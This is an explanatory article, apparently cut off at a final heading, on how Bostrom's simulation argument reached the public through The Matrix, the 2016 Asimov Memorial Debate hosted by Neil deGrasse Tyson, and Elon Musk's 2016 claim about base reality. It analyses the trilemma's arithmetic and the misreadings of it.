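# How the simulation argument reached the public: The Matrix, the 2016 Asimov debate, Elon Musk and the press

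## What does the simulation argument say, and how does it differ from The Matrix?

The simulation argument is a probabilistic argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003 in a paper called "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" He concluded that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilizations at our stage die out before they can simulate conscious minds, nearly all of those that gain the ability have no interest in using it, or we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation. Most people have heard of only the third possibility, through the film *The Matrix* (1999), a 2016 debate that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson hosted, and Elon Musk's remark the same year that the chance of our living in "base reality", the level that nobody simulates, is one in billions.

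The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. It is one of the three possibilities in Bostrom's trilemma, and a person can accept his argument while rejecting the hypothesis.

### The trilemma

In Bostrom's argument, a posthuman civilization is one that has built the technologies we already know are physically possible, in particular enormously powerful computers. An ancestor simulation is such a civilization's simulation of its own past, detailed enough that the people inside it are conscious.

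In *The Simulation Argument*, an essay for the Times Higher Education Supplement, Bostrom (2003) explained the reasoning without symbols. He supposed that a fair share of civilizations like ours survive to become posthuman, and that a fair share of the survivors use some of their computing power to simulate minds like ours. Each of them could run an astronomical number of such minds, so simulated minds would vastly outnumber biological ones. Anyone with experiences like ours should then think they are probably simulated. Avoiding that conclusion means rejecting one of the two suppositions, and so accepting either that almost all civilizations like ours go extinct before becoming posthuman or that almost none of the survivors are interested in simulating minds like ours.

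Both claims are stronger than they look. For the extinction branch, Bostrom imagined that every advanced civilization discovers some dangerous technology, which then destroys the civilization. The lack of interest would have to extend beyond governments, so that almost no posthuman civilization contained even a few rich individuals who wanted to run simulations and were free to do so.

### The arithmetic

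The 2003 paper puts this into a formula. Let fP be the share of human-level civilizations that become posthuman, fI the share of those that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilization before its posthuman stage. For every H people who live unsimulated lives there are then, on average, fP × fI × N × H simulated ones. H appears in every term and cancels, so the simulated share of all people like us is

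fP × fI × N / (fP × fI × N + 1)

If one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman (fP = 0.01), one in a hundred of those runs ancestor simulations (fI = 0.01), and each of these runs a million, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100. The share of people who are simulated is then 100/101, or about 99%, even though only one civilization in ten thousand runs simulations. If fI falls to 0.0000001, or one posthuman civilization in ten million, and the other two numbers stay the same, the product drops to 0.001 and the share to about 0.1%. Lowering fP to 0.0000001 instead would have the same effect, because the formula multiplies the two.

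Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but under the formula the simulated share falls below one half only if fP × fI is less than 1/N. Bostrom had reasons to think N could be huge. In *Why Make a Matrix?*, Bostrom (2005) estimated that one planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its power. If N is huge, fP or fI must be very small to keep the simulated share below one half, which is why the first two branches of the trilemma use "nearly all" rather than the weaker "most".

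The formula also contained a mistake that went unnoticed for years. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, pointed out that H cancels only if civilizations that run simulations and civilizations that never do have populations of roughly similar size. In a made-up example, one civilization has a trillion members over its history and dies out, while another becomes posthuman after only a billion people have lived and runs 100 simulations of its past. The formula puts the share of people who are simulated at 50/51, or 98%. But there are 100 billion simulated people and just over a trillion unsimulated ones, so the correct share is about 9%.

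Bostrom and Kulczycki offered two repairs, either of which preserves the trilemma. The simpler one assumes that civilizations that never run simulations have, on average, at most a million times as many people before the posthuman stage as those that do. This assumption is weak. If the simulating civilizations had about 100 billion people each, roughly the number born on Earth so far, the others would have to average more than 100 million billion to violate it. With 20 billion people alive at a time, that would take some 100 million years of neither dying out nor becoming posthuman. The other repair uses what we know about when we live. Every history that produces a fast enough computer chip contains exactly one person whose birth was, say, the billionth closest in time to that event. If you know that you are that person, the number of people in other civilizations no longer matters.

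### Consciousness and indifference

We can't conclude anything about ourselves from the number of simulated people without two further assumptions. One is that a computed mind can be conscious. Bostrom calls this substrate independence, the idea that experience depends on the computational structure of a brain and not on living tissue, so silicon could in principle support it too. In the newspaper essay he described this as widely though not universally accepted and took it for granted. Someone who thinks consciousness requires biology can reject the argument here, because we have experiences and so can't be simulated figures that lack them.

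The other assumption is the indifference principle. If you cannot tell which member of a group you are, your credence (degree of belief, between 0 and 1) that you are of a certain kind should equal that kind's share of the group. If 99% of people with experiences like yours are simulated and you have no other evidence about whether you are, your credence that you are simulated should be 0.99.

A natural objection is that we might be early, living before anyone has built the simulations. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, grants that this is possible and asks how probable it is. Simulated people also find themselves in what looks like an early period, so if everybody in that position guesses "early", almost everybody guesses wrong. The objection took up much of the later part of a 2019 conversation about the argument on Joe Rogan's podcast, where it came to be called Rogan's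 "fourth option".

The philosopher Brian Weatherson attacked the indifference step more systematically. According to Bostrom's summary in *The Simulation Argument*, a web page that collects the debate, Weatherson was prepared to accept everything up to that step, but he examined four ways of reading the indifference principle and found that none would support the conclusion. He even accepted that simulated people greatly outnumber the rest, which Bostrom does not. Bostrom replied that Weatherson had misinterpreted the principle. In *The Simulation Argument*, a reply to another critic, Bostrom (2009) separated two claims contained in "we are almost certainly simulated". The first is that almost all people with our sorts of experiences live in simulations. The second is that, if so, each of us should be nearly sure of being one of them. The indifference principle connects the first claim to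 the second, so a reader who rejects it can accept any estimate of how many people are simulated without concluding anything about themselves.

### What Bostrom himself believes

Bostrom says in the FAQ that the argument does not establish which of the three branches is true. He assigns a "substantial probability" to the hypothesis that we are in a simulation, but tends not to give a figure, partly because it would suggest more precision than he has. He sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the three branches, so he thinks we should give each a meaningful probability.

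He was more willing to give his own view earlier. In the 2003 newspaper essay he suggested assigning roughly equal probability to each of the three possibilities. In the 2005 essay he called a figure of "something like 20%" quite reasonable, and in 2009 he wrote that "we are probably not simulated". These statements do not match exactly, but none of them implies that the simulation hypothesis is more likely than not.

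According to the FAQ, people who hear the argument often accept it at once and say it is obvious which branch is true, but they pick different branches. Bostrom thinks many of them, perhaps all, are overconfident. Professional philosophers also disagree. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of "at least 25 percent or so". Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, finds that figure surprisingly high and does not take the hypothesis seriously as a view of our actual situation.

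Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, accepts the trilemma and argues for the branch on which almost nobody runs simulations. He argues that a civilization that cannot rule out being simulated should avoid simulating others for its own safety, because nested simulations use up the computing power of the unsimulated civilization that hosts them all, which may then shut them down. Bostrom answers that nearly every civilization would have to be this reluctant. In the worked example, with fP at 0.01 and N at a million, half of all people like us would be simulated even if only one posthuman civilization in ten thousand ignored the danger.

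### What the film has instead

*The Matrix* came out four years before Bostrom's paper, and the journalist Jesse Singal credits it with a giant increase in popular interest in the idea (Singal, in *Why You Should Hope That We're Living In A Simulation*). Its hero, Neo, believes he lives in a city in 1999. The year is really about 2199, and his body floats in a pod while machines feed his brain an artificial world and use him for power. He takes a red pill, wakes up in the pod and joins a rebellion. Bostrom opened his newspaper essay by calling this scenario "ridiculous", and he later remarked that brains make poor batteries. The essay offered the simulation argument as a related but more plausible idea.

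The most important difference is where the minds are. Neo has a biological brain outside the simulation, whereas in an ancestor simulation the brain is part of the program. Chalmers calls people like Neo "biosims" and wholly computed people "pure sims" in Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, an excerpt from his book *Reality+* (2022). The film has some pure sims, including Agent Smith, who hunts the rebels, but its ordinary human inhabitants are biosims. Each biosim needs a living brain that somebody has to grow, house and connect, and nobody could produce a million copies of human history that way. Pure sims need only more computing, so they could push N into the millions. By making ordinary humans biosims, the film leaves out what makes the simulated share so large in the argument. Daniel F. Galouye's 1964 novel *Simulacron-3* is a closer match, because most of its characters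 are pure sims.

Neo can wake up from the Matrix because he has a body outside it. A person in an ancestor simulation has no such body to wake up in. Bostrom allows only that the simulators might choose to copy someone into their own world and supply an artificial body there. He also doubts that Neo is justified in believing he has escaped. The rebels know that simulated worlds exist and that most of their compatriots never notice they are in one, so an apparent escape could easily be another simulated event. Chalmers points out that, for all Neo knows, the old world was the unsimulated one and the red pill put him into a simulation.

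The film also has villains, and its DVD case describes the everyday world as "an elaborate deception spun by all-powerful machines that control us". Bostrom's argument does not assume that simulators want to deceive or control us. In the 2005 essay he imagined historians from a world where Napoleon won who want to see how Europe would have fared had he lost, artists who make worlds as others make operas, and a tourist trade in past eras. He stressed that we know almost nothing about what simulators would want. He therefore advised people to keep using science and common sense to predict what happens next, much as they would if they were sure that the world was not a simulation.

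In The Matrix, Neo's déjà vu is a "glitch", a sign that the machines have just altered something. People have written to Bostrom to report similar glitches, including one who saw flickering pixels in the bathroom mirror. Bostrom is very skeptical. People hallucinate, misremember and sometimes lie, so we should expect such reports even if we don't live in a simulation, and these failings would be the more likely cause even if we do. Anyone able to build conscious minds could presumably also prevent errors, rewind and rerun the scene, or edit the memory of whoever noticed. Bostrom admits that this makes the hypothesis hard to test by direct observation, but he thinks indirect evidence is possible. If our civilization came close to posthuman technology with no serious danger in sight, the extinction branch would become less likely and the other two more likely.

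### An old doubt and a new argument

*The Matrix* retells a much older puzzle. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes asked how he could know that an evil demon was not feeding him false experiences. Twentieth-century philosophers replaced the demon with a scientist who keeps a brain in a vat. Because you cannot rule the scenario out, perhaps you do not know what you think you know. The puzzle relies only on this possibility and gives no reason to believe that you are in a vat, so you can still set the probability near zero.

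Bostrom insists that his argument differs in kind. He starts by trusting science, including what it implies about the limits of computing, and reasons to a conclusion about proportions. He would not worry if a few brains in vats existed somewhere in the universe, as long as ordinary brains vastly outnumbered them. One objection is that the argument undermines itself, because in a simulation the science would describe only the simulated world. Bostrom replies that at least one of the argument's three branches holds either way. If we are in a simulation, the simulation branch is true. If we are not, our evidence about computing is sound and the original reasoning holds.

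Philosophers, however, gave readers some encouragement to think that the argument was about the film. The version of the 2003 newspaper essay on Bostrom's own site has the subtitle "Why the Probability that You Are Living in a Matrix is Quite High". The newspaper's site has the plainer title *Playthings of a higher mind* (Bostrom and Mourby, 2003), and the second author contributed a survey of dystopias. The "Matrix" subtitle fits the essay badly, because the essay says it does not prove that we are simulated and recommends a probability of roughly one third for each branch. Bostrom's 2005 essay, written for a book on the film's sequels, uses "Matrix" throughout to mean a simulated world, and his FAQ still opens with a picture of Neo and his mentor Morpheus.

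Chalmers (2003) wrote *The Matrix as Metaphysics* for the film's official website. The paper mentions Bostrom's reasoning only briefly, and leaves out the possibilities that civilizations die out before they can run simulations or have no interest in running them. Chalmers argues that people who have always lived in a matrix are not wrong about nearly everything. On his account, being in a matrix means that computation underlies physics, that beings outside our space and time created the physical world, and that our minds sit outside that world and interact with it. Each would be surprising, but none would mean that there are no tables. People would have discovered what tables are made of, as they did with quantum mechanics. When Neo, still in the pod and bald, thinks "I have hair", he is right, because his word "hair" has always referred to the computed kind, and by the same reasoning the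 child in the film who tells him that there is no spoon is mistaken.

The result does not apply to every case. If somebody put you into a simulation of Las Vegas last night, your belief that you are in Las Vegas is false, because you learned the name in the outside world. Chalmers also has not persuaded everyone that objects in a simulation are real. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, he replies to a philosopher he calls Horgan, who rejects that claim.

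Bostrom agrees with Chalmers on this, though he discusses it more briefly. He writes in the FAQ that calling a simulated world not "really real" adds no clarity. The simulated world would be one part of a larger reality that also contained the computer and the people who built it. In his example from 2005, your nose would still be a real nose, and its reality would consist in what that computer was doing.

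## What was said at the 2016 Asimov debate, and what did Neil deGrasse Tyson believe?

On April 5, 2016, two months before Elon Musk's remark about base reality, the American Museum of Natural History in New York held a public debate on whether the universe is a simulation. It was the seventeenth in a yearly series in memory of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, and it sold out in three minutes. Neil deGrasse Tyson, who directs the museum's Hayden Planetarium, hosted it. According to the transcript, *2016 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (American Museum of Natural History, 2016), he told the audience that he was using the word "debate" loosely and that they should think of themselves as eavesdropping on scientists at a conference.

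Four of the five panelists were physicists: Zohreh Davoudi and Max Tegmark of MIT, James Gates of the University of Maryland and Lisa Randall of Harvard. The fifth was the philosopher David Chalmers. Gates had given Tyson the idea for the topic on the same stage a few years earlier. Tyson wanted Randall on the panel because he expected her to be a skeptic.

### How the panel presented Bostrom's argument

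*The Very Real Questions About a Simulated Universe*, the museum's preview of the event, put Bostrom's 2003 paper first on its reading list. Tegmark explained the paper's argument on stage. He said that the laws of physics allow computers powerful enough to simulate minds that feel just like ours, and that if we don't wipe ourselves out, the vast majority of minds will one day be inside such computers. If almost all minds are simulated, he said, we probably are too. Tyson said more briefly that if simulating universes becomes a pastime among those with powerful computers, we are probably in a simulated universe, even if one of the universes is real. Tegmark called that a fair summary.

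Tegmark and Tyson each included one of Bostrom's alternatives as an "if". Tegmark's condition was survival, and Tyson's was interest in running simulations. A listener is likely to hear an "if" as something to grant on the way to the conclusion, but in the trilemma the failure of either condition is itself one of the possible conclusions. Nobody on stage said this or stated all three possibilities. Chalmers returned to Bostrom's "statistical argument" late in the evening, but said only that we might come to have good reason to believe that many simulations exist.

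Randall asked why a higher species would bother to simulate us, and presented this as a problem for Bostrom. She didn't identify it as close to the second of his three possibilities, which requires almost every advanced civilization to lack interest in running such simulations. She added that people are mostly interested in themselves, but in an ancestor simulation that would be a motive, because the simulators are looking at their own past. Tegmark suggested instead that the simulators might care only about physics and that we might be a by-product.

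### Davoudi's cosmic rays

Davoudi studies the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. Physicists who simulate it cannot store the infinitely many points in even a small region of space, so they represent space-time as a finite grid, or lattice, inside a finite box. She had asked, with Silas Beane and Martin Savage, what would follow if someone were simulating our universe the same way, with similarly limited computing power.

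On a lattice, the relation between a particle's energy and its momentum departs slightly from special relativity. The best place to look for this is in the highest-energy cosmic rays, which carry orders of magnitude more energy than any particle an accelerator can produce. A lattice also has preferred directions, so these rays might arrive unevenly across the sky. Davoudi said in Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* (2020) that telescopes had not yet seen any such effect.

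Chalmers pointed out on stage that such a cosmic-ray signal would be evidence for something weaker than the simulation hypothesis, that the universe is some form of discrete computation. A simulation is a computation that somebody created for a purpose, and the signal wouldn't show whether anybody had created this one. Davoudi herself accepted in 2020 that base reality could have the same properties. In a blog post about the debate, Papayannopoulos (2016) separated the two ideas further than Chalmers had, arguing that a universe that computes need not run on any machine outside itself. He called Davoudi's case an ingenious but not especially convincing argument by analogy, since other hypotheses could explain the same data.

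Finding nothing would not settle much either. Bostrom sees little reason to think that advanced simulators would use such a crude method, and he notes that Beane, Davoudi and Savage mention improved lattice techniques, already routine among physicists, that remove this kind of trace. He also thinks a uniform grid across the whole observable universe would be absurdly wasteful, since simulators could use a rough model of each person's surroundings and fill in detail when somebody looked.

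Bostrom and Davoudi mean different things by "simulation". Davoudi warned the panel against comparisons with computer games. In a physicist's simulation, you put in the laws of nature, leave it alone and watch what emerges. Bostrom's ancestor simulation only has to give its inhabitants convincing experiences. During the audience questions, Chalmers described something similar, a "just-in-time" simulation whose makers had started with him in Australia and then had to add New York when he moved there. Davoudi doubted that anyone in our universe could simulate a whole universe like it, given the physical limits on computing speed and memory, though a universe with other laws might allow it. Bostrom readily accepts this doubt, because his argument doesn't require simulating a whole universe.

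Chalmers also thought that no experiment could prove we are *not* simulated, because the simulators could have planted whatever evidence we found. But he said we would have a pretty good reason to believe we are simulated if the stars rearranged themselves into a message announcing it. Bostrom would prefer not to look for such evidence. Following the philosopher Preston Greene, he suggests that simulators who want to know how unsimulated civilizations develop might shut down a simulation whose inhabitants had discovered they were simulated. He thinks his own argument doesn't carry this risk, because unsimulated people would reason the same way, so the simulated history would not diverge from the unsimulated one. On stage, Tegmark advised living an interesting life so that the simulators don't get bored.

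### Gates's codes

When Tyson introduced Gates as someone whose research had made him consider that somebody programmed us, Gates disagreed at once. He had found error-correcting codes in equations about supersymmetry, a proposal that every known kind of particle has an undiscovered partner. Error-correcting codes add extra digits to a message so that the receiver can detect and repair mistakes, and web browsers depend on them. Gates said that, having found them in those equations, he could no longer call people like Tegmark crazy.

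Randall replied that any universe that lasts will need some way of stopping errors from spreading, whether or not anybody is simulating it. Gates welcomed the point. He said the only other place in nature where he had found such codes was genetics, and that nobody concludes from DNA that life is a programmed simulation. When people told him he must believe in simulations, he said, he answered "no, actually I don't". He added that the codes might not even belong to our universe, and that if experiments never confirm supersymmetry, his result is "an interesting mathematical fairytale".

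Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, a report on the debate, listed the codes among the reasons to think we might be virtual. It quoted the remark about Tegmark but left out the denial.

### Two objections to the count

Randall mainly objected that Bostrom's probabilities are not well defined. She said that by probability alone she was very likely to be Chinese, because there are many more Chinese people than Americans, but she clearly wasn't. This example is weak because Randall knows her nationality, so the indifference principle does not apply to it. She has no comparable way to check whether she is simulated.

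Her point about infinity is better. If the universe contains infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones, neither group has a definite share of the total. Bostrom deliberately left this case out of the 2003 paper. He later suggested drawing a sphere, at the lowest level of reality, around the computer that runs our simulation and calculating what share of the people inside it are simulated. As the sphere grows without limit, the value that this share approaches replaces the simple fraction. He argues that cosmologists need a rule like this anyway. In an infinite universe every possible observation may occur somewhere, so a theory can be tested only if it makes some observations more typical than others.

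After explaining the argument, Tegmark said there was "something fishy" about it. If it persuades you that you are simulated, you can run it again, because the physics of your simulated world also allows enormous computers full of simulated minds. You would then conclude that you are doubly simulated, then triply, and so on. He traced the problem to the premise about computing power, which depends on the physics of the unsimulated universe at the bottom. If we are simulated, we have no access to that physics.

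The regress does little harm to the argument, because Bostrom counts all simulated people together, whatever their level, and the levels would stop wherever the computing power ran out. But we don't know what the bottom universe is like, and that is a real difficulty for anyone who uses the argument to show that we *are* simulated, which is how Tegmark had presented it. Bostrom's reply to the charge that the argument undermines itself covers this case too, but it defends only his conclusion that at least one of three possibilities is true, which the panel had not heard.

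### Seventeen percent, forty-two percent

At the end of the debate, Tyson asked each panelist how likely it is that we are in a simulation: "Just a number. Go." Davoudi declined to give one. Tegmark said 17%, Gates 1%, Randall "effectively zero" and Chalmers 42%. The audience laughed at 17 and again at 42, which is the answer to life, the universe and everything in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Chalmers had already joked that evening that we live at level 42. His more considered figure is the 25% or more mentioned earlier.

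These numbers are guesses and shouldn't be treated as the findings of five experts. None of the panelists gave a reason for their number, and the panel had never settled whether "simulation" meant Davoudi's kind or Bostrom's. Lewin (2016) reported in *Is the Universe a Simulation?* that the guesses were also slightly higher than the ones the panelists had given just before the debate.

The numbers show fairly well how far apart the panelists were. The estimates would have been more informative if Tyson had also asked about the other two branches of Bostrom's trilemma. Anyone who accepts the trilemma and gives the simulation hypothesis 1% must give at least 99% to those two together. Gates, who gave it 1%, may believe that, or he may reject one of Bostrom's premises, for instance that a computer could be conscious.

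### Tyson and the chimpanzees

Tyson then said, "I think the likelihood may be very high," and offered a thought experiment as evidence. Chimpanzees share more than 98% of our DNA and cannot do trigonometry. He then imagined a being as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. To that being we would be "drooling, blithering idiots", and it would see Stephen Hawking as we see a clever toddler. Tyson found it easy to imagine that such a being created everything in our lives for its entertainment. He said that if we ever learn this is true, he would be the only one in the room who wasn't surprised.

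Tyson's thought experiment differs from Bostrom's argument, which he had summarized earlier in the evening, because it involves no count of minds. The gap between chimpanzees and people shows that one species can be far more intelligent than another, which makes a still more intelligent one conceivable. But it gives no reason to think that such a being exists or that it made us. We are far more intelligent than chimpanzees, and we did not make them. At most, the thought experiment answers the objection that no mind could be capable of simulating us, which is far from showing that the likelihood that we are simulated is "very high".

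Scientific American reported that Tyson "put the odds at 50-50", but the transcript contains no such figure. Tyson went through the panelists' numbers and added none of his own. He may have given the figure to the reporter offstage, but it is hard to reconcile with his statement on stage that the chances may be very high. IBTimes UK kept to his words in its headline, *Chances of universe being computer simulation 'may be very high'*. ExtremeTech's headline, which Slashdot passed on, dropped the "may" and used "Very Likely".

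### Tyson since 2016

Tyson later put the odds that we live in a simulation at "better than 50-50", in a 2018 interview with NBC News, and said he wished he could find a strong argument against the idea. He has returned to the subject repeatedly on his show, StarTalk, where Bostrom has been a guest. In 2020 he and his co-host, the comedian Chuck Nice, were delighted by Nice's suggestion that the programmer set the speed of light as a limit to stop us reaching other galaxies before they are ready.

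In StarTalk's *“Is Our Universe a Simulation?” with Brian Greene*, Greene, a physicist, told Tyson a version of the argument with even fewer conditions than the versions at the museum. Greene said that if computers can produce worlds that feel real to their inhabitants, simulated universes will eventually far outnumber real ones because they are so much easier to make. He assumed that somebody survives to make them and wants to.

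Some time after the 2018 interview, Tyson told Nice that he had found his strong argument against the simulation hypothesis. He credited it to his friend J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, and said "that changes my life". The argument starts with a chain in which a real universe simulates a second, the second simulates a third, and so on. Every universe in the chain except the last can simulate another. We cannot, so either we are in the real universe and nobody has built a simulation yet, or we are in the last link. In a chain of a thousand universes, 999 have an ability that we lack. It would be a strange coincidence to find ourselves in the remaining one, so a long chain looks unlikely.

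The weak point is the assumption that simulated universes form a chain. Bostrom supposes that a civilization that runs simulations runs a great many, which would form a branching tree. Suppose the real universe runs ten simulations, each of those runs ten, and each of those runs ten more before the computing power runs out. That makes 1,111 universes, of which the last thousand are simulated and cannot simulate anything themselves. Bostrom calls such worlds "leaf nodes" and expects most civilizations to live in one unless the real universe allows infinite computation. The astronomer David Kipping reasons similarly in the 2020 Scientific American article that each generation has less computing power to pass on, so most simulated realities cannot produce conscious simulations of their own.

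Our inability to build simulations is still some evidence that we aren't simulated. If there were no simulations anywhere, everyone would lack the ability, while only about 90% of universes in this tree lack it. Someone who started with even odds between these two cases should therefore move to about 53 to 47 against being simulated. Even this small shift ignores the fact that people in an ancestor simulation would also seem to live too early to build one.

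Gott is best known for assuming that we are not in a special position among observers. In StarTalk's *A Cosmic Conversation with J. Richard Gott III*, he applied this principle to space travel. If humanity were going to settle a billion planets, the chance of finding ourselves on the first would be one in a billion, so he doubts that it will happen. The principle also counts against our being in the last universe of a long chain, because that position is special, but it doesn't if the universes form a tree, where being last is ordinary. The comparison with planets is imperfect because we can see that we live on humanity's home planet, which Gott can use as evidence, but we can't see whether we live in base reality.

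Tyson remained interested in simulation theory after changing his mind. In February 2026 he discussed it on the podcast Mayim Bialik's Breakdown, in the episode *Are We Smart Enough to Understand the Universe?* (2026). The producers advertised the episode with a version of the chimpanzee comparison, asking whether humanity is "just a 1% DNA shift away from being an alien science project".

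## What did Elon Musk claim in 2016, and does it follow?

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, made his remark about base reality at the Code Conference on the evening of June 1, 2016. The news site Recode held this annual meeting of technology leaders in Rancho Palos Verdes, California. The journalist Josh Topolsky asked Musk whether an advanced civilization could have built a simulation like our existence, and whether we might already be in it. According to the Australian Computer Society's *Elon Musk says We're Likely Living in a Simulation* (2016), Musk interrupted before Topolsky had finished. He said he had talked about this so often that he and his brother had agreed to ban the subject in hot tubs.

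He then gave what he considered the strongest argument that we are probably simulated. Forty years earlier there was Pong, "two rectangles and a dot", and now millions of people play photorealistic 3D games together. "If you assume any rate of improvement at all", he said, games will become indistinguishable from reality. Even if progress slowed by a factor of a thousand, he said, we could imagine the world 10,000 years from now, which is nothing on an evolutionary scale. Such games would run on any PC or set-top box, of which there would probably be billions. It would seem to follow, he said, that "the odds that we're in base reality is one in billions". He asked Topolsky whether the argument had a flaw.

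Snopes (2017), a fact-checking site, printed the longest transcription, and other outlets give the central passage in almost the same words. The accounts differ on what came next. TheBlaze's *Elon Musk Estimates Chance That We're NOT Living in a Computer Simulation* (2016) reports that Topolsky pressed Musk on whether the answer was yes, and that Musk replied "probably". According to Teslarati, a Tesla news site, Topolsky said the argument made sense and asked what Musk himself thought, and Musk answered, "There's a one in billions chance we're in base reality." He may well have said both, although "probably" is a far weaker claim.

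Musk finished by saying that we should perhaps hope to be simulated, because if civilization stops advancing, a calamity may be the reason. He said that either we will create simulations that nobody can tell from reality or civilization will cease to exist, and he called these "the two options."

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the reasoning looks like this:

1. Games went from Pong to photorealism in forty years.
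2. If they keep improving at any rate, they will become indistinguishable from reality.
3. Billions of devices will run these games.
4. There will then be billions of simulated worlds containing people with experiences like ours, and only one base reality.
5. We cannot tell which of these worlds we are in, so we should consider each equally likely.
6. The chance that we are in base reality is therefore one in billions.

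Musk's conclusion depends on the fourth and fifth steps, which he did not state. The fifth is a form of Bostrom's indifference principle. Bostrom derives the large number of simulated people from the physical limits of computing rather than from a trend in games. He mentions the progress of computer graphics in his FAQ, but only to make realistic simulations easier to imagine.

Musk allows for extinction in his closing remark, but he leaves out Bostrom's other alternative to our being simulated, which is that advanced civilizations have no interest in running such simulations. A civilization could love games and still forbid any with conscious characters, for instance because it thought such games cruel. Musk's use of games as his example makes the omission easy to miss, because people already spend a great deal of money on games and a future civilization with no interest in them is hard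 to picture.

### Does any rate of improvement suffice?

Something can improve forever without reaching a given level. Suppose games close 20% of the gap with reality in one decade, 10% of the original gap in the next, 5% in the one after, and so on. They get better every decade but never close more than 40% of the gap. Musk's conclusion requires progress that doesn't shrink toward nothing like this, which is a stronger assumption than improvement at "any rate".

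In Musk's own illustration, progress slows to a thousandth of its present speed, so 10,000 years bring only as much progress as ten years bring now. The example therefore works only if the games of 2016 were about a decade away from being indistinguishable from reality. Musk could choose a longer period, since his argument doesn't depend on the figure of 10,000 years, but civilization would then have to survive for longer. If the risk of extinction were one in 10,000 each year, a civilization would have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 100,000. Slower progress therefore makes the extinction branch of the trilemma more likely.

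### Players and characters

A game can look perfectly real to its player without any of the other characters being conscious, because they only have to look and talk like people. Bostrom's argument requires the characters themselves to be conscious, which Musk never mentioned. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk* attributed to him the idea that future generations will simulate people of the past, and added that good enough simulations would probably be conscious. Both ideas come from Bostrom, and neither is in the remarks that Gizmodo quoted.

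Musk could mean that we are players who have forgotten our lives outside the game, which is close to *The Matrix*. On that reading, the chance that we are in base reality is far higher than one in billions, because every player is also a person in base reality. If everyone spent half their waking hours in games that hid the outside world, the chance of being in base reality at any given waking moment would be one in two.

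The philosopher Riccardo Manzotti told Snopes that nobody has ever perceived a simulated world, because a person in virtual reality sees real colors on a real screen and mistakes them for the colors of something else. This objection also concerns players. It may be a fair criticism of the idea that games will turn into a second reality, but it does not affect Bostrom's simulated people, who have no eyes outside the computer and no screen in front of them.

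If Musk is counting the characters in games, he has to assume that games will have conscious characters. The Federalist's *Elon Musk Prefers Living Inside A Computer Game To God* called this a huge assumption and asked why designers would want such characters. It cited the philosopher Ned Block, who thinks a being could in theory take in information and act on it just as we do without feeling anything. If so, game makers could create convincing characters that aren't conscious. This objection is strong for commercial games but weaker for ancestor simulations, since some simulators may want to recreate the people of the past and not just their behavior.

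The characters would also need experiences like ours. Bostrom writes in the FAQ that he focused on ancestor simulations because it is less clear that the indifference principle applies across observers with very different experiences. Billions of devices would presumably run many games about dragons or space battles, and conscious characters whose experiences were very unlike ours would not obviously affect our estimate of whether we are simulated.

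### Where "one in billions" comes from

If there is one base world and N simulations, each with as many conscious people as the base world, the chance of being in the base world is 1/(N + 1). That chance is one in four with three simulations and almost exactly one in a billion with a billion. Musk's division is right under these assumptions.

Musk's count of worlds is less secure, because the number of devices doesn't determine the number of worlds. He assumed one world per device, though he had described modern games as having millions of people playing together. If a million players share each world, a billion devices run only a thousand worlds, and the chance of base reality is one in 1,001. But one device could also run many worlds over the years, which would raise the number.

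The more serious problem is that 1/(N + 1) applies only if the simulations exist at some point in history. Let p be the credence that one of Bostrom's first two propositions is true, in which case we are almost certainly in base reality. The overall chance is then roughly

p + (1 − p) / (N + 1)

If each of the three propositions gets a credence of one third, p is two thirds. With N at a billion, the second term is only about a third of a billionth, so the chance of base reality is about 67%. A larger N hardly changes this, because the first term, p, does not depend on N. Even someone who is 99% sure that the first two propositions are both false must give base reality a chance of at least 1%, which is ten million times one in a billion.

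Musk's figure therefore requires p to be no more than about one in a billion. He would have to be that sure that more than a tiny fraction of civilizations avoid destroying themselves, and that more than a tiny fraction are interested in running simulations. He would need the same confidence that computed minds can be conscious, because any doubt about that also raises the chance that we live in base reality. Nobody has evidence that strong about the future of civilizations or about consciousness.

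### Did he mean the odds conditionally?

A more charitable reading is that Musk was giving the odds assuming progress continues, without saying how likely that is. Some of his words fit this. He began with "if you assume", said that the conclusion "would seem to follow", and ended by acknowledging that a calamity might stop civilization. On this reading, "probably" is his overall estimate, and "one in billions" is his estimate if extinction is ruled out.

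Some of Musk's other words don't fit a conditional reading well. Between the "if" and the odds, he said that we are "clearly on a trajectory" to such games, which treats the assumption as a fact. In Teslarati's account, he also gave the same odds without any condition when Topolsky asked for his own opinion. But at the same conference he warned that people might become something like house cats to AI, and Gizmodo recalled that he had once called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Someone with these fears may doubt that nearly all civilizations destroy themselves, but can hardly put the chance at one in a billion.

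The conditional reading is therefore probably the better account of what Musk believed, though he didn't state it consistently on stage. But it fixes only part of the argument, because continued progress doesn't guarantee that anyone will want to run ancestor simulations or that the characters in a game will be conscious.

The missing option also explains why his closing hope sounds so bleak. If simulation and extinction were the only possibilities, learning that we are not simulated would mean that civilization is doomed. If each of the trilemma's three propositions instead has a probability of one third, the same discovery would raise the probability of extinction only to one half. The other half would go to the possibility that civilizations survive but don't run simulations.

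Bostrom told Quartz in the week of the conference that being simulated could be very good or very bad, depending on what the simulators wanted (*We talked to the Oxford philosopher who gave Elon Musk the theory*). He was more cautious than Musk about the odds, saying that we lack "strong enough evidence to rule out any of these three possibilities". He was flattered that Musk had taken up the argument, since most philosophy papers "languish on shelves in dusty libraries". Quartz presented Musk's version as a simplified reconstruction of Bostrom's, but The Conversation wrongly reported that Bostrom had drawn "the same conclusion" in 2003.

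### What if one is Elon Musk?

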